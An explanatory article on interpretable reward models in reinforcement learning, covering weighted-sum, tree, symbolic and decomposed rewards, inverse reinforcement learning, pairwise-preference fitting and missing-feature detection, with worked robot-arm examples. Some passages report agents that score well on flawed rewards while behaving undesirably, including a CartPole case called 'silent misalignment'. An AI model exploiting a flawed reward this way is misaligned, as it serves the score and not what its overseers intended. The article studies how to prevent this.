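# Interpretable Reward Models: Linear, Tree-Structured, Symbolic and Decomposed Rewards

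## Reward models and what makes one readable

An interpretable reward model is a rule for scoring an artificial agent's behaviour that a person can read and check. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a score after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total score as large as possible. The rule that produces the scores is called the reward function, and it determines what the agent tries to do. Engineers now often use machine learning to obtain this rule too, usually as a neural network, but a reader can learn almost nothing about what the network rewards from its thousands of numerical parameters. Simpler forms are easier to read, such as weighted sums of measured quantities, decision trees, formulas, short programs, and totals made up of labelled parts. Most of the work on them concerns control problems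 such as robot arms, simulated flight, driving and video games.

A state describes the situation at one moment; for a robot arm, it might include the joint angles and the positions of nearby objects. An action is what the agent does in that state, such as turning a joint by two degrees. The environment then moves to a new state according to its dynamics, the physical or programmed rules of change. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Many systems also discount rewards, shrinking each one a little for every step of delay. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. A feature is a named, measured quantity, such as the distance from a cup to a laptop.

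In this invented example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee past a laptop in runs of ten steps. The cup comes within 20 cm of the laptop in none of the steps in run A, 4 in run B and all 10 in run C. A person who watches the three runs prefers A to B and B to C. The setting comes from real research. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) uses a seven-jointed arm that has to keep a cup away from a laptop. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a similar scene with four features that matter: distance to the laptop, distance to a person, height above the table, and how upright the cup is.

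### Why people learn rewards instead of writing them

A designer could write a one-line reward for the cup that subtracts a point for every step within 20 cm of the laptop. An agent trained on that reward has no reason to keep the cup upright or to deliver it. If the designer adds terms for those things, they must decide how many centimetres of clearance a slight tilt is worth, and few people can put a number on that. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg to warn that a simple reward which roughly captures the goal often produces behaviour that scores well but leaves people dissatisfied.

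Experts make the same mistake. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to reward functions from published work on self-driving and found flaws in nearly all of them. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) still describe reward design as done mostly by experts, commonly by trial and error.

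One way around the problem is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour. It needs someone who can demonstrate the task, and a demonstration can be consistent with several reward functions. Bobu and colleagues point out that if a person guides the arm around the laptop once, the robot could equally infer that the person wanted the cup upright or likes curved paths.

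Pairwise comparisons require less skill than demonstrations. A person can judge which of two backflips looks better without being able to do a backflip or steer a many-jointed robot through one. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long. The contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair, so each task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The agents learned most of the simulated-robot and Atari tasks with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) also cites experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and gave more consistent answers.

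### From comparisons to a reward

To turn "A is better than B" into a reward function, a learning algorithm needs an assumption about how rewards produce answers. Nearly everyone uses a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It takes the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to be the logistic function of the difference in returns:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))/\beta}}$$

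Here $G$ is the return and $\beta$, the temperature, sets how noisy the person's judgement is. When the returns are equal, the probability of preferring A is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's return rises further above B's. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap in Elo points determines one player's chance of beating the other.

Suppose the reward in the cup example is −0.5 for each step within 20 cm and 0 otherwise, with a temperature of 1. The returns are 0 for run A, −2 for run B and −5 for run C. The formula gives an 88% chance that the person prefers A to B and a 95% chance that they prefer B to C. The fitting algorithm looks for the reward that makes the person's actual answers likely. The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the chosen answers. The −0.5 rule has a loss of about 0.18 on these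 two answers. A rule that ignores the laptop gives each answer a 50% chance and has a loss of 1.39.

The formula makes two unrealistic assumptions about people. It implies that they almost never make mistakes when one option is far better, but a tired contractor sometimes presses the wrong button regardless of what the clips show. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the answer is random, which caps the predicted probability of either answer at 95%. The formula also assumes that the person weighs every feature. Merker and colleagues give each feature in each question a separate attention weight, which they set to zero if the robot has told the person to disregard that feature.

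*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that, with unlimited data, noisy comparisons carry more information about the reward than noiseless ones. How often a person picks the worse run shows how much worse it is, while a person who never errs reveals only the order. The result depends heavily on the noise following the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The cup example has one answer per pair, which gives only an order, and a penalty of 0.1 per step would reproduce that order as well as a penalty of 5. This ambiguity matters little for training because, as Shi and Knox note, multiplying all the weights of a linear reward by the same positive number leaves its preferences unchanged.

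### What a neural reward hides

Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for the reward as well as the policy, and most later work has done the same. Such a network can easily learn to rank runs A, B and C correctly from their joint angles and object positions. It may do so using the distance to the laptop, or the height of the cup if the cup happened to travel lower in run C. The network outputs a number for any state, but that number does not show which quantity produced it, where the threshold lies if there is one, or what the network would output in a part of the room that no run visited.

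When a reward isn't readable, the usual check is to train an agent on it and watch how the agent behaves. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, object that this requires running the whole resource-intensive training process first, and they show that it can also mislead. They used CartPole, a simulation in which a cart has to balance a pole. The true reward required the pole to stay within 12° of upright and the cart to stay within 2.4 units of the centre of its track. Kalra and Brown generated comparisons from randomly moving carts, whose poles nearly always fell long before the cart reached the edge. A small decision tree fitted to these comparisons learned to reward small pole angles but had no clear boundary for the cart's position. An agent trained on it still performed well from the normal starting point.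 Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment. They reported the same bias in a neural reward fitted to the same data. A reader can notice the missing boundary in the tree's diagram, but to find it in the neural reward they would have to think of starting the cart at the edge of the track.

### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

The tree in that experiment is interpretable by design, meaning that the researchers restricted the model to a readable form before fitting it. The alternative is to keep the neural network and explain it afterwards, often with a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one. Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate matches the original. The literature on explainable reinforcement learning mostly applies this distinction to policies, but *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), a review of more than 250 papers,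 also applies it to the formal description of the task, which includes the reward function.

The best-known case against explaining a model afterwards comes from outside reinforcement learning, in Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would equal the model and make it redundant. Even a surrogate that closely matches the model's outputs can rely on different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may respond only to age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A surrogate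 for the cup network could likewise attribute to the laptop scores that depend on height.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is more accepting of explanations added afterwards, because people explain their own decisions usefully although nobody can inspect the workings of their brains. He is also more critical of linear models and decision trees, which he denies are interpretable as such, since a weighted sum of thousands of features or a very deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Both points apply to reward models, but an engineer has an option that a court using COMPAS does not, which is to discard the network and train the agent on the surrogate. The surrogate is then the reward, so reading it involves no approximation, although it may perform worse.

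### Three tests of readability

If a model's form doesn't guarantee that it is readable, readers need to test the particular model. Lipton's strictest test, which he calls simulatability, is whether a person can compute the output by hand, in reasonable time, from the inputs and the parameters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies this test to decision trees by limiting their depth, and to symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit data. Whether a model passes depends on its size. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. Bewley and colleagues describe reward trees with around 20 leaves as small enough to interpret whole. A leaf is an end point of the tree, and every state that reaches it gets the same reward. Twenty leaves is a generous limit by Rudin's figure, although scoring a single state means following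 only one path.

Another test, which Lipton calls decomposability, is whether each part of the model has a meaning. A weight makes sense only if its feature does, so a weight on "steps within 20 cm of the laptop" passes and a weight on "input 37" fails. Even a weight on a meaningful feature can mislead, because its value depends on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, flu risk may appear to rise or fall with vaccination, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

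The remaining test is whether a person can trace each prediction to the data behind it. Lipton does not list this test (his third notion concerns the training algorithm), but it matters for rewards because the data are somebody's judgements, which a reader may want to dispute. In a tree for the cup example, the leaf "within 20 cm" would hold 14 steps, 4 from run B and 10 from run C, and its low reward would trace back to two answers. Bewley and colleagues traced rewards this way on a simulated flying task, where the comparisons came from an oracle (a known reward function used in place of a human judge). One leaf of their tree gave a very low reward for flying below an altitude of 50. It held 30 steps from four trajectories. In all 49 comparisons they found between a trajectory that visited this leaf and one that visited its neighbour, the oracle had preferred the one that stayed out of this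 leaf. Tracing also exposed a leaf whose reward was based on a single step from one otherwise good flight.

A reward model can pass all three tests and still leave some questions open. Different rewards can induce the same behaviour, so even unlimited demonstrations may fail to single out one of them, as Skalse and colleagues show. Reading the reward is also not enough to determine the policy, which depends on the environment's dynamics and on how well training went.

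### The forms compared

The readable forms differ in how much a designer has to provide and in what kinds of preference they can represent.

| Form | What a person reads | What a designer must supply | What the form can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One weight per feature | The complete list of features | Fixed trade-offs; thresholds and combinations only if a feature already contains them |
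| Tree | Yes-or-no questions about features, and a reward at each leaf | Candidate features and a limit on size | Thresholds and combinations of conditions; smooth changes only as steps |
| Soft tree | What each branching point responds to, and a reward at each leaf | The depth, and the possible reward values or their range | Smooth blends of leaves; can work directly from images |
| Formula or program | An expression, or lines of code | Variables and the operations allowed on them | Whatever those operations can build, including curves and, with memory, dependence on earlier events |
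| Labelled sum | How much each named part contributes | The labels and the division into parts | As much as the parts can, and a part may itself be unreadable |

A soft tree sends each input down every branch with some probability, so gradient descent can train it as it would a neural network. But the reward is then an average over all the leaves, which is impractical to work out by hand. Kalra and Brown therefore also tried using only the most probable leaf, which restores a short chain of decisions but gives the agent a coarser signal to learn from.

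*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) is a recent example of the use of formulas. It handles rewards that depend on earlier events as well as the present state, and uses readable formulas as the conditions for moving between stages of a task. The labelled sum has the simplest definition, which Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) give in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* as $R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a)$, where $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action and each $c$ is a type of reward with its own meaning, such as spill risk or progress towards the table.

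For runs A, B and C, the choice of form hardly matters. "Minus 0.5 times the number of close steps" is a weighted sum with one feature, and a tree with one question could represent the same rule. The choice matters once the person adds that closeness only matters when the cup is full. A tree can represent this with a second question. A weighted sum with one weight for closeness and one for fullness must apply the same penalty for closeness whether the cup is full or empty, unless the designer adds "close and full" as a feature. Shi and Knox accept this limitation and repeat Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's argument from 2000 that a linear reward is generally enough because the features can represent curves and thresholds. That holds if the designer knows which features to build, but Bobu and colleagues consider it impossible to write a complete list in advance for most real tasks.

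## Fitting a weighted sum of named features

When a designer has a workable list of features, people need to supply much less data. Bobu and colleagues explain that a short list rules out most of the functions a neural network could fit to the same demonstrations, so it takes fewer demonstrations to choose among the rest. The simplest way to use the list is a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

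### Only the feature totals matter

For a state $s$ with features $\phi_1$ to $\phi_k$, the linear reward is

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they come outside the sum when the rewards along a trajectory $\xi$ are added up:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_t w \cdot \phi(s_t) = w \cdot \sum_t \phi(s_t) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

$\Phi(\xi)$ is the list of feature totals for the run. The returns of 0, −2 and −5 in the cup example are totals of 0, 4 and 10 close steps multiplied by a weight of −0.5. Only these totals affect the return, so a run that passes the laptop four times for one step each gets the same return as a run that stays there for four steps in a row. A person who minds lingering more than passing needs a separate feature for lingering.

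*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) defines a policy's feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ as the average discounted total of each feature. The policy's value is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so with four features, four numbers per policy are enough to compare any two policies under any weights $w$.

### Matching an expert's totals

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) starts by describing every reward function under which an observed policy is optimal. This set is always too large to be useful as it stands. For example, it includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. The paper then gives three algorithms for picking a reward from the set, two of which assume that the whole policy is known. The Gradient's explanatory article *Learning from humans* describes the more practical case, in which only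 sampled trajectories are available and the reward is a linear function of features.

Abbeel and Ng changed the target. They stopped trying to identify the expert's reward and looked for a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's. If the two lists of totals are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other, and the true weights have a length of at most 1, the two policies' values can differ by at most $\epsilon$, whatever the true weights are:

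$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \epsilon$$

Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with a random policy and measure its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is $\epsilon$ or less.
4. Otherwise train a new policy on those weights, measure its feature expectations, and go back to step 2.

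Suppose the first policy carries the cup straight past the laptop. The widest margin comes from a negative weight on closeness to the laptop, so the next policy stays away from it but tips the cup. Step 2 then adds a negative weight on tilt. The process continues until no weights of the allowed size separate the expert from all the policies. At that point at least one policy does nearly as well as the expert under the true weights, and a person can look through the policies and pick one.

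Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds and gave a sufficient number of demonstrations. For four features, a discount factor of 0.9, 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, their formula gives about 4,060 demonstrations. Far fewer were enough in their experiments, which used a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 blocks, with rewards on a few of the blocks. Each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. The algorithm came close to the expert after a few trajectories, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more or never did.

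Their other experiment used a simulated highway with 15 features: five for the car's lane or position off the road, and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and a person chose one of the resulting policies by inspection. In every case the chosen policy visibly copied the style. The experiment had no true reward to score the policies against, but Abbeel and Ng published the learned weights. Two of the five styles show how far those weights can be trusted.

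| Style | | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Share of driver's time | 0% | 0% | 13% | 20% | 60% | 7% |
| | Learned weight | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Right lane nasty | Share of driver's time | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 29% | 71% |
| | Learned weight | 0.108 | −0.0001 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |

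The "nice" driver wanted to avoid collisions and preferred the right lane, then the middle, then the left. The weights have sensible signs and the right lane has the highest, but the weights for the left and middle lanes are practically equal. The "nasty" driver drove off the road on the right and came back to hit cars. That driver spent 71% of the time off the road, yet the weight for being there is slightly lower than the weight for the right lane. Nine other weights, for various distances to the nearest car, also affect the driving, so the lane weights can't be interpreted on their own. Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights, because the algorithm only has to match the driver's feature totals.

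### Choosing one distribution: maximum entropy

Matching totals leaves the behaviour ambiguous too. Suppose a person's demonstrations average 2 close steps per run. A robot that follows run A half the time and run B half the time matches that average. So does a robot that follows run A 80% of the time and run C 20% of the time. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve this by choosing the distribution over trajectories that matches the totals and is otherwise as spread out as possible, so that it contains no preference the totals don't require. When the environment has no randomness, the probability of a trajectory is then

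$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{w \cdot \Phi(\xi)}}{Z(w)}$$

where $Z(w)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible trajectories. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and higher returns are exponentially more likely. If there are only two trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with a temperature of 1.

Fitting means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The slope of the log-probability with respect to each weight is the demonstrator's average total for that feature minus the model's. If runs A, B and C are the only ones possible, a weight of −0.5 predicts an average of 0.53 close steps. The demonstrator's average is 2, so the fitting procedure moves the weight up towards zero. The weight settles at about −0.2, where the model gives the three runs probabilities of 63%, 28% and 9%. The two averages match there, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies.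 There are no false optima if the environment has no randomness.

Real problems have too many trajectories to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the end states, adding up the exponentiated rewards of every path that could follow each action. This gives the probability of each action in each state. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each state, and from those the expected feature totals. When outcomes are random, they use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on how people behave.

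Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS records from 25 drivers over 12 weeks covered more than 100,000 miles, on a road network with over 300,000 segments. Each route had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. After cleaning the data, they trained on a fifth of the trips and tested on the other 7,403. Given a trip's start and end, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route, 75.3% for a maximum-margin method and 77.3% for a model that assigns probabilities one junction at a time. The gain over the junction model is small but statistically significant. They also converted the weights into seconds of delay for each kind of road and turn, by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour. Each extra road segment counts as a 1.4-second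 delay. The test measured how well the weights predict routes together, so individual weights may not reflect drivers' real preferences.

### Fitting comparisons without infinite weights

Pairwise comparisons use the same feature totals, since the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference in returns, $w \cdot (\Phi(A) - \Phi(B))$. The two answers in the cup example don't contradict each other, so a larger penalty always fits better:

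| Weight per close step | Chance of A over B | Chance of B over C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 65% | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 88% | 95% | 0.18 |
| −1 | 98% | 99.8% | 0.02 |
| −2 | 99.97% | 99.999% | 0.0003 |

The loss keeps falling as the weight becomes more negative and never reaches a minimum, so an algorithm left running will push the weight towards minus infinity. Inconsistent answers prevent this. If the person compares A with B four times and prefers A three times, the best-fitting weight is −0.27, which gives A a 75% chance of being preferred. But a person who answers only ten or twenty questions may well give no inconsistent answers.

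The usual remedy is to limit the size of the weights. Merker and colleagues, for example, require the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. The fit then mainly determines the ratios between weights, and the designer has to set the noise level separately. Once the squares add up to 1, one weight can grow in magnitude only if another shrinks.

A penalty also works, and the kind of penalty affects readability. An L1 penalty adds $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$ to the loss, where the designer chooses $\lambda$. In the cup example with $\lambda = 1$, the weight stops at about −0.44, because beyond that point the loss falls more slowly than the penalty rises. The L1 penalty rises at the same rate however small the weight is, so a feature's weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it slightly reduces the loss faster than $\lambda$ per unit of weight. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero,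 so it shrinks weights without removing them. A model with five nonzero weights and fifty zeros is much easier to read than one with fifty-five small weights.

Researchers have used sparse rewards since the start of the field. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell used an L1 penalty so that few states would have a non-zero reward. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their taxi weights with an algorithm that has a similar effect. They also cite Dudík and Schapire's result that if the demonstrations determine each feature total only to within some margin of error, the maximum-entropy solution is the one with an L1 penalty, and features with wider margins get larger penalties. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, where about nine blocks in ten had no reward, the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when the researchers told it which blocks had non-zero rewards.

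### Choosing which pair to show

Asking about random pairs wastes answers, because many pairs differ in ways the robot has already learned about. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose each pair to be informative. Their method keeps a probability distribution over a region of possible weights. Each pair of trajectories splits this region with a flat boundary between the weights that favour A and those that favour B. An answer makes one side less likely, and the method searches for the pair whose answer would remove the most volume. It creates both trajectories itself, subject to the physics of the car or robot, instead of picking them from a library. In simulated driving, it reached the desired reward faster than a version without this selection and a version that didn't create its own trajectories. They also ran a study with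 human participants. Creating a pair takes computing time, and Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, reduced the wait by using approximations to select several pairs at once.

The volume an answer removes is a poor measure of how much the robot learns from it. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, argues that a robot which simply minimises its uncertainty may ask questions that people find very hard to answer. Suppose the robot asks someone to compare two identical trajectories. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, every candidate set of weights gives each answer a 50% chance, so either answer halves the probability of every candidate. This counts as removing half the volume, but the candidates' relative probabilities stay the same, so the robot learns nothing.

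The paper's alternative is information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights once the person answers. Suppose the robot thinks the weight on closeness is equally likely to be −0.5 or 0. Asking the person to compare runs A and C gains 0.29 bits, B and C 0.21 bits, and A and B 0.13 bits. Comparing two identical runs gains nothing. The most informative question here is also the easiest, since a person who cares about the laptop will almost certainly choose A over C. Merker and colleagues use the same criterion and cite MAPLE, a 2025 system by Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein that uses language models to choose questions and make them easier to answer.

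### When weights mislead

Even well-fitted weights can mislead a reader, most often because the features are on different scales. Suppose the cup reward has a weight of −0.5 per close step and −0.02 per degree of tilt per step. Closeness to the laptop looks 25 times as important as tilt, but ten steps at a tilt of 45° cost 9 points and ten steps beside the laptop cost 5. Measuring tilt in radians would multiply its weight by 57 without changing the robot's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1, and Ziebart and colleagues use seconds, which makes the weights easier to compare. Even then, a reader needs to know how much each feature varies in practice, because a large weight on a feature that hardly changes has little effect.

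Correlated features are harder to deal with. Suppose the cup also travelled low over the table in exactly the steps when it was near the laptop. The totals for "low" are then also 0, 4 and 10, and any two weights that add up to −0.5 give the same returns, so the comparisons cannot separate them. A squared penalty splits the weight equally, which suggests that the person cares about both features. An L1 penalty is the same for every split, so tiny differences in the data can determine the result. If the cup was low for nine steps of run C instead of ten, the whole weight goes to the laptop feature. If it was low for ten steps of run C but five of run B instead of four, the whole weight goes to the height feature. A one-step difference in one run therefore determines which rule the reader sees, and the two rules disagree when the cup travels high above the laptop.

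The data may also contain no evidence about a weight. If the cup stayed upright in all three runs, the tilt totals are equal and cancel in every comparison, so the prior or penalty alone determines the weight on tilt. An L1 penalty sets it to zero, which is also the weight a reader would see if the person didn't care about spills.

### Asking about features the data left open

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues assume that a person has given demonstrations but paid too little attention to some features, such as the distance to another person. They use their earlier technique, based on variance in the demonstrations, to sort the relevant features into well-taught and underspecified. A language model (GPT-5.2) votes ten times on whether each feature matters for the task. These results determine the prior, the distribution over weights before the first question. Well-taught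 features keep the values learned from the demonstrations, underspecified features start with no assumption, and irrelevant ones start close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, so selecting pairs by information gain yields ones that differ in those features. The robot can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

They simulated the cup scene and one in which the arm carries a utensil near a stove, each with four relevant features and four distractors. They left one or two relevant features underspecified, in 20 combinations. They scored each method by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest, scaled by the range of rewards in the test set. On average, the new prior beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene.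 When the sorting step mislabelled a well-taught feature as underspecified, the method discarded good information and began at a disadvantage.

Telling people which features to focus on helped at first but could later hurt. With one underspecified feature, the score peaked after a few questions and then declined. Answers about the distance to a person increased that feature's weight. Because the length of the weight vector was limited, the weights on the laptop and the tilt shrank, and no new answers addressed those features to counter this. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the respondent's attention as the uncertain features are settled, but they have not tested this.

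Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions, with the new prior, the explanations, both, or neither. The prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and together they improved it more than either did alone. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload. The researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of features and simulated the flawed demonstrations, so the study tested the questions but not the diagnosis that chooses them.

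They also tried the method on a real arm carrying a knife around a kitchen with a stove and a cat, using a box in place of the cat. The learning took place offline in a simulated model, and the arm executed only the highest-ranked trajectories. When the distance to the cat was underspecified, the arm still carried the knife much closer to the cat after ten questions with standard active learning, while with the new prior it kept the knife clear. A separate problem was that the stove feature measured distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the gripper could pass close to the stove's edge and still be counted as a safe distance away.

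## Finding and repairing a missing feature

Merker and colleagues generate questions whose answers adjust the weights of features that the robot already measures. If the designer never listed tilt, the reward has no weight for it, and more answers can't add one. Someone has to notice that the feature is missing and define it in a way that the robot can compute.

### What a gap looks like in the data

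Suppose the person compares two more runs, D and E. The cup stays more than 20 cm from the laptop in both, but the arm holds it upright in D and tilts it by 45° for ten steps in E. The person prefers D. The cup reward's only feature is the number of close steps, which is 0 in both runs, so both returns are 0 whatever the weight. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore gives D a 50% chance of being preferred, and fitting the weight cannot reduce the loss on this answer, which is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Adding a tilt feature with a weight of −0.02 per degree per step lowers E's return to −9 and the loss to about 0.0001. Until someone adds that feature, the reward does not depend on tilt, so more training will not teach the robot to hold the cup level.

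A single loss of 0.69 is weak evidence of a missing feature, because a correct model would have the same loss for a person who has no preference and answers at random. Repeating the question distinguishes the two cases, since someone answering at random would choose D ten times out of ten with a probability of only about one in a thousand.

A missing feature is harder to spot when the runs also differ in a known feature. Suppose D had spent one step close to the laptop and the person still preferred it to the tilted run E. If the algorithm fits this answer together with the two earlier ones (A over B, B over C), the weight is about −0.54 and the predicted chance that the person prefers D is 37%. In the previous section, an inconsistent answer kept the weight from diverging to minus infinity, and a missing feature has the same effect. The designer sees a plausible weight and one badly predicted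 answer, which is easy to dismiss as the person's mistake.

The pair is also not enough to identify the missing feature. D and E may differ in speed, height or path length too, and any of these would break the tie as well as tilt does.

### Estimating how well the features explain a person

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a test that a robot can run on demonstrations. The robot estimates the weights $w$ and, along with them, a confidence value $c$ for how closely the person's behaviour follows those weights:

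$$P(\xi \mid w, c) = \frac{e^{c\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi)}}{Z(w, c)}$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula with an extra factor $c$, the inverse of the Bradley–Terry temperature. When $c$ is 0, every trajectory is equally likely, as if the person moved the arm at random. When $c$ is large, the person almost always picks the best trajectory under $w$. Doubling the weights and halving $c$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the researchers fix the length of the weight vector at 1 to make values of $c$ comparable.

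The robot keeps a grid of possible weights $w$ and confidence values $c$ and starts with all combinations equally likely. After each demonstration, it multiplies each combination's probability by the probability that combination gave the demonstration, then rescales. It approximates $Z$ using a sample of 1,500 trajectories instead of all possible ones. If the most likely $c$ is below a threshold for every candidate $w$, the robot treats its feature set as unable to explain what the person did.

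Twelve people guided a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup over a laptop from a shelf to a table. The robot had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, confidence was low for every candidate set of weights. A detour around a person's body lengthens the path without improving any of the robot's three features, so no weighting of those features explains it well.

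The test did not detect the missing feature in a variant with a different starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also kept clear of the laptop, so from those the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The other participants took a short path past the laptop, which lowered the robot's confidence when it used all twelve demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues expect missing features to go undetected more often with larger feature sets, because some combination of features will explain almost any single input.

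The test would also miss the gap in the original runs D and E, because an answer about two runs with equal returns gives no information about confidence. The researchers tested demonstrations and physical corrections, not pairwise comparisons.

### False alarms

A careless person also produces a low value, as does a careful one whose idea of the task differs from the designer's formula. The table feature summed the cup's distance from the table over every step, so the optimal run lowered the cup to table height at once and kept it there. Most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration of this kind did not clearly identify the weights, even though the robot had exactly the right feature, but all twelve together were enough to indicate the correct weights.

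More data helps a robot tell carelessness from a missing feature, which it can't do when it has to react to a single push. Two of the twelve laptop demonstrations came too close to the laptop, and including them cut the most likely confidence from around 100, for one good demonstration, to around 1, but the probability still concentrated on the correct weights. When the demonstrations avoided the person's body, which the robot had no feature for, the probability stayed spread over all the weights.

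For a push, the estimate compares the person's effort with the least effort that would have had the same effect on the known features:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$$

Here $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that produces the same feature totals, $k$ is the number of joints and $\lambda$ is the assumed penalty on effort. Suppose there are seven joints, $\lambda = 1$ and the push has a squared size of 10. If the person pushes almost straight down to lower the cup, the smallest equivalent push might have a squared size of 9, which gives a confidence of 3.5. If the person is twisting the cup upright and lowers it a little by accident, the smallest equivalent push might have a squared size of 1, which gives a confidence of 0.39. A clumsy attempt to lower the cup could also give 0.39.

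In a separate trial, 12 other people each made deliberate corrections, and the estimate was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature. The researchers used these labelled corrections to convert the estimate into a probability that the known features explain the push. The robot then scales its weight update by that probability, so it learns fully from a push it can explain and ignores one it can't. In a study with another 12 people, this reduced errors when the robot lacked the relevant feature and made no significant difference when it had the feature. The robot still did not learn what those people wanted, and only avoided changing other weights by mistake. If it wrongly concludes that a feature is missing, it also ignores a correction it could have used.

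### Teaching the feature with traces

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, gave the robot a way to fill the gap. Their method, FERL for short, works in five steps:

1. The robot follows the best trajectory under its current reward. When a person pushes the arm, it computes the confidence from the first deviation it records.
2. If the confidence is 0.1 or more, it skips to step 5.
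3. Otherwise it stops and asks the person for feature traces.
4. It trains a small neural network on the traces and adds the network's output to the feature list with a weight of 0.
5. It uses the original push to update the weights, plans a new trajectory and carries on.

The researchers set the threshold of 0.1 without much tuning, and it has no general meaning because the confidence depends on the assumed penalty for effort and the units of the push. A false alarm at step 2 wastes the person's time on teaching a feature that the robot already has. The list would then contain two nearly identical features, which would cause the same problem as any correlated pair.

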